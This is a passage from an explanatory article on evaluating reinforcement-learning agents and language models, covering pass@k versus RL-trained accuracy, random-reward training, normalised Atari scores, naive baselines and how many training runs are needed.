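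Memory also helps only if what the agent learns stays true. Procgen's games are deterministic, so a dead end remains a dead end. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a long history may add little when the environment changes very randomly. The locked room is an extreme case. The correct button changes after every press, so knowing which buttons have failed is useless. If the button stayed the same throughout each visit, an agent that never repeated a press would always escape within ten presses, while the random policy would still fail about a third of the time.

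## Repeated sampling from language models: one correct answer in many attempts

In the locked room, each random press had only a 10% chance of opening the door, but ten presses raised the chance to 65.1%. Extra attempts can also help language models, because a model normally samples its words at random and can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With enough attempts, a model can have a higher pass@k than a reinforcement-trained version of itself, even when the trained version is far more likely to be right the first time.

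### How pass@k works

If each answer is independent and has probability $p$ of being correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model's score on a set of problems is the average over the problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers to each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. The standard estimate is

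$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. For example, suppose one of four sampled answers is correct and $k$ is 2. Three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed accuracy of 0.25 into the first formula would give 0.44, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The standard estimate is unbiased, but when $n$ equals $k$ it can only be 0 or 1 for each problem, so it is least precise at the largest $k$.

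The table below compares three invented models on two problems. The trained model always solves the first problem and never solves the second. The untrained model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 5% of the time. The guesser picks at random from 1,000 possible answers.

| Attempts | Trained | Untrained | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 50% | 50.1% | 0.6% |
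| 64 | 50% | 98.1% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 63.2% |

The untrained model overtakes the trained one at six attempts. More attempts don't help the trained model because it repeats the same answers, succeeding on the first problem and failing on the second. Pass@k therefore favours varied answers as $k$ grows, because even a small chance of success per attempt eventually earns almost full credit.

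The guesser overtakes the trained model at 693 attempts despite having no skill. The example is realistic because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guesser would have a 90% chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes a training method for reasoning, leaves out purely multiple-choice tests for this reason.

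### Base models against their trained versions

A base model is a language model before reinforcement learning. Training it further with an automatic checker is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter mathematical version, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, on six sets of problems. They also tested models that write code and one that answers mathematical questions about images. (Those models had already had other training before the reinforcement learning.)

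The trained models led when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models trained by other groups started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the 2024 AIME and still eventually fell behind.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves. They tested it on 821 competition problems from Omni-MATH, which were similar to its training problems, and on the easier MATH500. Reinforce++ is a training algorithm, like GRPO.

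| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps, GRPO had nearly tripled accuracy on Omni-MATH, but it solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model when each problem was given 256 attempts. But with as many attempts, Reinforce++ stayed slightly ahead of the base model on both Omni-MATH and MATH500, as did GRPO on MATH500 after 150 steps. These leads are under 2 points, so it would be safer to call them ties.

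Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. However, someone guessing 1,024 times per problem would also solve about 19 on average.

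To test whether guessing explained the result, the researchers removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed. They also read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. On the hardest AIME problems, the model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The same pattern appeared in coding, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the manual checks covered very few problems.

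In an independent experiment with an exact checker, the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the training method. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained models to combine given numbers into a target number with the help of a calculator. On 1,024 new problems, a model trained only on worked examples scored 35.8% with one attempt and 73.7% with 16. Reinforcement learning with RLOO++ raised the one-attempt score to 56.8% but lowered the 16-attempt score to 70.8%. Another method, DAPO, raised both scores, to 66.0% and 76.6%.

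### Does training really remove abilities?

Longer training made the results in the table above worse, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, accuracy on two difficult test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Longer training could still help, however. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model first strengthens the good answers it already gives often, while better but rarer answers hardly change because the model almost never samples them. Once the common answers are close to certain, their probabilities rise more slowly, and a rare answer can become more likely if the model samples it.

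Their explanation starts from the usual practice of sampling eight answers per problem during training. If even one of the eight is correct, the model's success rate is probably around 1/8, so its pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that on borderline problems, a model may settle on a wrong approach before it samples any of its rare correct answers.

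The problems that could raise pass@256 are the ones where none of the eight answers is correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training struggles with these problems because there is no success to reinforce. Yet when Chen and colleagues trained a model only on such problems, where it could learn only which answers to avoid, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Even ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the average can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems.

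Training can also create new abilities by making each step of a solution more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem only 0.24% of the time, but if training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the model solves it 17% of the time. With 128 attempts, the chance of solving the problem at least once would rise from about 27% to almost 100%, so training would improve pass@k even at large $k$.

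Another objection is that a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by DAPO, using another language model to check each solution several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it had none on Minerva. The checking model can make mistakes, but the AIME results suggest that much of the base model's apparent lead there came from correct answers reached through bad reasoning.

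In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose Cover@τ, the proportion of problems that a model answers correctly in at least a share $\tau$ of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the untrained model scores 100% if $\tau$ is 5% and 0% if it is 50%, while the trained model scores 50% at both thresholds. The guesser scores 0% at both.

If $G(\tau)$ is the Cover@τ score, the two measures have an exact relationship:

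$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of the scores at every threshold. At $k=1$ all thresholds are weighted equally, but at $k=64$ those below 10% get 99.9% of the weight.

Dragoi and colleagues tested this on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model reached a pass@k of 100% by 8,192 attempts, as a guesser would. On a harder version, its large lead at thresholds below 1% mostly disappeared by 2.5%. The threshold also affects how trained models rank. On a set of integration problems, GRPO solved the most at a threshold of 20% (66.0%, against 62.0% for another method, KL-Cov), but KL-Cov led at 80%, by 56.3% to 48.7%. A threshold is useful for someone who needs reliability, but it could exclude a rare correct solution that would be valuable to someone able to recognise it.

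### Random rewards and agent tasks

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, an audit by Che, Yan and colleagues (September 2026), found that random rewards during training could increase the number of tasks an agent solved at least once in many attempts. The team studied agents that learn to predict what they will observe after each action. Normally, the reward is higher when the prediction is closer to what happens. The team also trained one agent to predict observations from unrelated moments and another with rewards decided by a coin toss. As in the compiler study, the agents had learned policies, and only the reward was random.

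They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. In the results below, the model could see a list of allowed actions.

| Training reward | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 64 attempts | Steps spent in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| Correct observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 3.3% |
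| Unrelated observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 2.1% |
| Coin toss | 30.4% | 87.2% | 1.9% |

The coin-toss agent did much better than the untrained model with both one attempt and 64. Compared with the agent trained on correct observations, it was less successful with one attempt but slightly more successful with 64. The same pattern appeared on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks. With one attempt, the coin-toss agent scored 1.25% and the agent trained on correct observations scored 1.65%, but with 64 attempts they scored 16.0% and 11.5%. But on ALFWorld without the list of actions, the coin-toss agent did better than the other agent with both one attempt and 64.

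The gains were smaller on VisualWebArena, where agents use simulated websites. Random-reward training raised single-attempt success from 11.5% to 12.7% and pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8%. Che and colleagues describe the pass@64 gain as 14.3%, which is the relative increase. In absolute terms, the agent solved ten more of the 201 tasks.

They link the improvement to more varied choices and less repetition. On ALFWorld with the list, the coin-toss agent compared alternative actions in 12.7% of the steps they sampled, up from 7.7% before training, and it almost stopped looping. This explanation is plausible, given that loops held back the agents in the mazes. But the agent also got better at giving commands that worked, and the share of steps with no successful action fell from 63% to 20%. That could explain much of the gain by itself, and the study doesn't separate these effects.

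### Random rewards and ordinary accuracy

The gain from random rewards on MATH-500, mentioned in the compiler section, was in ordinary accuracy, not in success over many attempts. Early reports found large gains of this kind mainly in Qwen-Math models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. But they note that Oertell and colleagues (2025) found no consistent improvement and sometimes a decline.

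Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found the effect in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies from different stages of its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't fully explain the gains. They compared a copy from the end of general training on web text with one from soon after the developers switched to more selective data. Both copies then learned from the same sampled answers and random rewards, in 16 runs each.

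When the answers came from the later copy, the later copy's accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points, from 13.5%, and the earlier copy's rose by 2.9 points, from 2.5%. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points. The best run in the experiment reached 80.0%, but its group gained only 4.5 points on average. Reporting the best of 16 training runs is a kind of repeated sampling, and it gives little information about what a single run is likely to achieve.

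Mao and colleagues suggest that the later copy already had useful skills that training could bring out without information about which answers were correct. In another test, they replaced the questions with random text. Accuracy still reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never rose above 23% without it.

### When many attempts are useful

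Pass@k is the right measure when someone can check every answer easily and reliably. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can discard the programs that fail and keep one that works. In the two-problem example, the untrained model would solve both problems after an average of 25 attempts in total, while the trained model would never solve the second. If nobody can check the answers and the user has to accept the first one, the trained model is right 50% of the time and the untrained model 12.5%.

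A checker that makes mistakes becomes less useful as $k$ grows. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that can't solve a problem has a 92% chance of appearing to solve it in 256 attempts. The extra work also matters, since someone using a base model with $k=64$ has to generate and check up to 64 answers instead of one.

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find out which problems a model can solve at all, rather than how useful it would be in practice. That is a reasonable research question even without a practical way to pick out the correct answer, provided guessing is unlikely to succeed. Agents add a further difficulty because an attempt can change their environment. A simulated website can be reset after each of 64 attempts, but on a real shopping site the first failed attempt may already have ordered the wrong item.

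## Reporting practices that expose or hide a reversal

Which agent comes first in a results table can depend on the number of attempts, which episodes go into the average, what a score of zero means, and how many times the researchers repeated the training.

### Averaging steps over successes only

Researchers often report how many steps an agent needs to finish a task. If they leave out the tasks it never finished, an agent that solves more tasks can look slower. Suppose there are 100 tasks, half of which take 2 steps and half 20. An agent that solves only the easy half averages 2 steps per solved task. An agent that solves all 100 averages 11, so it looks more than five times slower, although it is just as fast on every task the other agent can do.

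Reporting the success rate beside the step count exposes the reversal, because few readers would prefer an agent that averages 2 steps and solves 50% of the tasks to one that averages 11 steps and solves 100%. Comparing the agents only on the tasks both solved also exposes it, because each averages 2 steps on those tasks.

Another option is to count every failure as using all the steps allowed. With a limit of 30 steps, the weaker agent then averages 16 steps and the stronger one 11. But with a limit of 20, both average 11, so readers need to know the limit and how many episodes reached it.

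The limit can also change what the agent learns. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, early experiments had no limit, and a typical agent took a few thousand steps to finish its first episode. A later version ends each episode after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues trained the same algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made its performance look much better and more consistent, partly because no episode could go very badly and partly because a stuck agent soon started over. They recommend a limit of at least 10,000 steps for this task.

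Leaving out failed training runs has much the same effect as leaving out failed episodes. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2018 comparison of two algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on a simulated running robot. The original study used 5 training runs. With 30, SAC's average was lower than the published one and the runs varied more. The average matched once the agent started with 10,000 random actions, a step that appeared in some of the published code but not in the paper. The variation matched most closely when they kept only the best 5 of the 30 runs. This shows how much selecting runs can improve a result, though it doesn't prove that the original researchers did so. With better settings for DDPG and no random start for either algorithm, DDPG did at least as well as SAC.

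### Scores relative to a random policy

Atari games score on such different scales that a raw score means little by itself. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists average scores for a random policy that range from −20.7 in Pong to 10,780 in Crazy Climber. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced these games as a test bed, considered dividing each score by the absolute value of the random policy's score. In Freeway, where a random policy scores close to 0, dividing this way turned ordinary scores of 10 to 20 into thousands. It also made the result depend on the score at which a game starts.

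The usual formula now is

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}.$$

A random policy scores 0, a human player scores 1 (or 100%), and a negative value means that the agent did worse than random.

A well-known table with negative values is in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero. MuZero learns to predict how a game will develop and uses the predictions to plan. These are 6 of its 57 games:

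| Game | Random | Human | MuZero | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 476,764 | 28,487% |
| River Raid | 1,339 | 17,118 | 323,417 | 2,041% |
| Tennis | −23.84 | −8.27 | 0.00 | 153% |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0.00 | 3.4% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 | −10.6% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 | −100.9% |

In Skiing, MuZero scored as far below the random policy as the human scored above it. Readers cannot see this from MuZero's mean of 4,999% and median of 2,041% over all 57 games. If it had matched the human in Skiing, the mean would have risen only to 5,003% and the median would have stayed the same.

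*Agent57* (2020) also reports the 5th percentile, to show how agents do in their worst games. MuZero's is 0.03%, so it learned almost nothing in some games. The 5th percentile still doesn't show MuZero's negative scores, because they occur in only 2 of the 57 games, or 3.5%. The simplest remedy is to state how many games the agent played worse than a random policy, and which ones.

### Do recent agents still score below random?

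The strongest agents stopped scoring below humans on individual Atari games several years ago. Agent57 beat the human score in all 57 games, although it needed 78 billion frames of play to do so in Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that beat all 57 human scores within 390 million frames and had a 5th-percentile human-normalized score of 119%.

Other agents still fall below random. *MiniZero* (2023) tested four versions of MuZero's method, and all scored between −26,459 and −31,808 in Skiing, or about −73% to −115% using the references in the table above, although their average scores over all the games were between 341% and 485%. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gives BCQ, one of the algorithms from the sepsis study, a score of −0.009 in Bank Heist, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to −0.001. If zero represents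 a random policy, as it usually does, BCQ was slightly worse than random even with the best quarter of the settings tested.

When a normalised score is near zero, its sign can depend on which random-policy score is used as the reference. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average of −16,111 in Skiing for its agent, which gives a normalised score of 0.08 with a random-policy score of −17,098. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists the random policy's score as −15,287, which would change the same result to −0.08. Many studies copy these reference scores from a 2015 paper instead of rerunning the random policy, so a table should at least name the set it uses. Rerunning the policy is better because a different time limit or starting position can change its score.

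Dividing an agent's lead over a random policy by another trained agent's lead can also misrank the two agents when the other agent scores below random. Suppose a random policy scores 100, an older agent 80 and a new agent 90. The new agent's normalised score is (90 − 100)/(80 − 100), or 0.5, which makes it look half as good as the older agent even though it scored higher. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) inverts the fraction when both agents are below random, which gives 2. But if the new agent scored 110, the inversion would not apply, and its normalised score would be −0.5 despite beating both the older agent and the random policy. Reporting the three raw scores would avoid the confusion.

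### Whether random play is a good zero

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) objected to using the value of acting at random as a reference point because it varies too much between environments. In the building game Minecraft, an agent pressing random keys would hardly change anything, so the outcome would be only slightly worse than if nobody had deployed it. In other environments, random actions could do great damage. If the value of acting at random were scored as zero, a score of zero would therefore mean almost no harm in one environment and disaster in another.

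The objection seems right for their purpose of defining catastrophe. It matters less for a single game, where the random score only has to show what an agent can earn without skill. The harmfulness of random play in Skiing therefore doesn't change what MuZero's −100.9% means.

The objection is stronger for averages over many games, because the random score also affects the unit of measurement, which is the gap between the human and random scores. In Time Pilot, the human scored only 47% more than the random policy, so the gap is small and MuZero's normalised score is very large. That one game accounts for a tenth of MuZero's mean normalised score over 57 games.

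A random policy can also score worse than doing nothing, which makes the random baseline too easy to beat. MuZero averaged exactly 0.00 in Tennis over 1,000 episodes. An agent that never let anyone finish a point would get the same score and seem to play at 153% of human level. The 0.00 in Pitfall is similar, since a random policy loses points there and an agent that avoided everything might lose none. These scores don't prove that MuZero was merely avoiding lost points, but a do-nothing baseline would help show whether it was.

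Different naive baselines reveal different faults, so it makes sense to run more than one. *The Arcade Learning Environment* used 37 simple agents: a random policy, one policy for each of the 18 actions that always chose that action, and 18 perturbed versions. For the Procgen mazes, a policy that couldn't see the screen showed how far an agent could get without using its observations.

Patterson and colleagues recommend such baselines even when earlier studies left them out. One of them submitted a paper about an agent that played the card game hearts well against people and against the best search program. A reviewer asked for results against a random agent because the scores were otherwise impossible to judge. The comparison strengthened the paper by showing that both programs were very strong. Patterson and colleagues also suggest adding an oracle, an agent given information the others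 lack, to show how much room for improvement remains.

Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AtariBench*, follow this practice with models that take in both images and text. Their results for 20 Atari games include a random policy, which ranked near the bottom, and specialised reinforcement-learning agents, which came first in 14 of the 16 games where they were available. Each run lasts 30 seconds, and a game that ends early restarts at once, so telling a model to stay alive can't raise its score just by making the game last longer.

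Fu and colleagues also check that the best model beats random play by at least 0.8 standard deviations in each game. Dropping games that fail this check is reasonable because they can't separate good models from bad ones. But a benchmark that excludes these games can't show how common they are, and the random policy's low rank may partly reflect the choice of games.

### How many training runs are enough

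Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different agents because chance affects the starting network and what the agent experiences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that most studies used only 3 to 10 runs per task and compared averages without any measure of uncertainty.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" reports 100 training runs for each of five algorithms on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. It then draws smaller groups from those runs to estimate what a typical study might have reported. The median score over the games varied so much that a reliable comparison needed about 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. For an algorithm called SPR,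 using 5 runs instead of 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a rival.

One study, which presented the algorithm CURL as an improvement, reported the best score an agent reached during training, while most studies reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it did far better than CURL.

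"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean (IQM). With 26 games and 10 runs of each, the IQM leaves out the 65 lowest and 65 highest of the 260 normalised scores and averages the other 130. A few huge scores can't dominate it, the way Time Pilot dominates MuZero's mean. It also needs far fewer runs than the median to give a precise estimate, because it uses half of the scores instead of the one or two in the middle.

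A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling each game's runs separately, much as the sepsis study resampled patients, and calculating the IQM each time. The middle 95% of these IQMs form the interval. The intervals were reliable with about 10 runs but too narrow with 3.

Many researchers have adopted the method without the extra runs. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, report that giving an Atari agent a form of memory raised its IQM by 35.6%. Their 95% bootstrap intervals come from only 3 runs per game. The improvement is large enough that it may well be real, but the intervals for individual games are not very reliable.

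The IQM can also hide the kind of failure that a negative score reveals. MuZero's IQM across 57 games is about 2,574%, but this leaves out the 14 lowest scores, including those for Skiing and Solaris. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human level. Scores above the target count as meeting it, so success in one game can't make up for failure in another. MuZero's gap is about 0.12, and Skiing alone accounts for more than a quarter of it.

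Patterson and colleagues similarly worry about using the IQM for runs of a single task. They trained DQN many times on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and about 5% of the runs went very badly. A study with 10 runs has a 60% chance of including none of these, and would then overestimate the average and report an interval that is too narrow. About 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals, and about 30 gave an accurate average. The IQM would look stable much sooner because it ignores the failures. Patterson and colleagues consider 5 runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even 30 can be too few if failures are rare and severe.

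A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average, and it shrinks as they add runs. A tolerance interval shows the range in which most individual agents fall, say 90% of them, and it stays wide if the agents really differ. Anyone who plans to train one agent and use it probably needs a tolerance interval.

Even with good intervals, the ranking can depend on the summary statistic. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) ranks algorithms by their average score over the last tenth of training, with five runs per game. When the study averages over all of training instead, IQN and Rainbow swap places. Both rankings can be correct, since the first measures performance at the end of training and the second also rewards learning quickly.

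### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

A confidence interval describes the error that comes from limited data. More data can't correct a metric that measures the wrong thing, and it may make the wrong conclusion look certain.

In the locked room, the random policy opens the door half as often per step as the learned one, but its mean of episode ratios is higher, at 0.235 compared with 0.20. After 100 episodes, the random policy's 95% interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.29, which includes 0.20, so a careful researcher would call the comparison unclear. After 10,000 episodes, the interval would be 0.230 to 0.241, and the same researcher would confidently report that the random policy was better.

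Normalising the score doesn't help either. *ANO* (2026) scores simulated robots with a version of the Atari formula that replaces the human with an expert agent trained by TD3. The random Humanoid described earlier had a return of 120 and TD3's had 5,165. A Humanoid that stands still and earns 5,000 would therefore score

$$\frac{5{,}000-120}{5{,}165-120}=0.97,$$

or 97% of expert level. If all thirty training runs produced robots that stood still, the interval around that figure would have almost no width.

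### A model results table

The table below applies these practices to a harder version of the locked room. The limit is still 10 steps, but the learned policy now misreads one notice in five, and a misread notice always leads it to a wrong button. When it samples its actions, it presses the button it rates highest 90% of the time and one of the other nine 10% of the time. The last column shows results when the policy gets three attempts with the same notice.

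| Policy | Choice of actions | Return per episode | Success rate | Time-outs | Steps per episode (all episodes) | Reward per step (pooled ratio) | Success within 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Greedy | 0.80 | 80% | 20% | 6.0 | 0.133 | 80% |
| Learned | Sampled | 0.81 | 81% | 19% | 6.1 | 0.134 | 84% |
| Random | Sampled | 0.65 | 65% | 35% | 6.5 | 0.100 | 96% |
| Do nothing | Fixed | 0 | 0% | 100% | 10.0 | 0 | 0% |

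If return and success rate differ, readers can tell that the agent is also rewarded for something other than opening the door. The number of time-outs shows how much the step count depends on the limit on episode length. The step count covers all episodes because counting only successes would make the random policy look faster than the greedy one, at 4.6 steps versus 5. Naming the averaging rule matters because the mean of the per-episode ratios would rank the random policy above the greedy one, at 0.235 versus 0.16.

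The second column shows whether a low score might come from greedy evaluation rather than from what the agent learned. The attempt budget in the last column reveals a real reversal. The learned policy misreads the same notice on every attempt, so extra attempts help it very little, while the random policy has a new chance of success with each press. The two naive baselines show what an agent can earn by acting without skill and by doing nothing.

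These are exact values for an invented task. A real table would also give the number of training runs and an interval for each learned policy, and the repeated runs would take most of the computing time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 5 runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. At that rate, 10 runs would take over 2,000 days and 30 runs over 6,000 days.

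The other additions need much less compute on simulated tasks. The naive baselines need no training, and comparing greedy with sampled actions only means testing the same agent twice. Recording time-outs and steps takes almost no extra compute. But with large language models, testing itself is expensive. The GPT-6 Astra run on ARC-AGI-3 that cost $17,332 would cost about $52,000 with three attempts at every game.

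Patterson and colleagues reject a small budget as a reason for using too few runs. They point out that a laboratory that could afford only one rat would have to study a different question, and they advise researchers to choose an experiment small enough to run properly.
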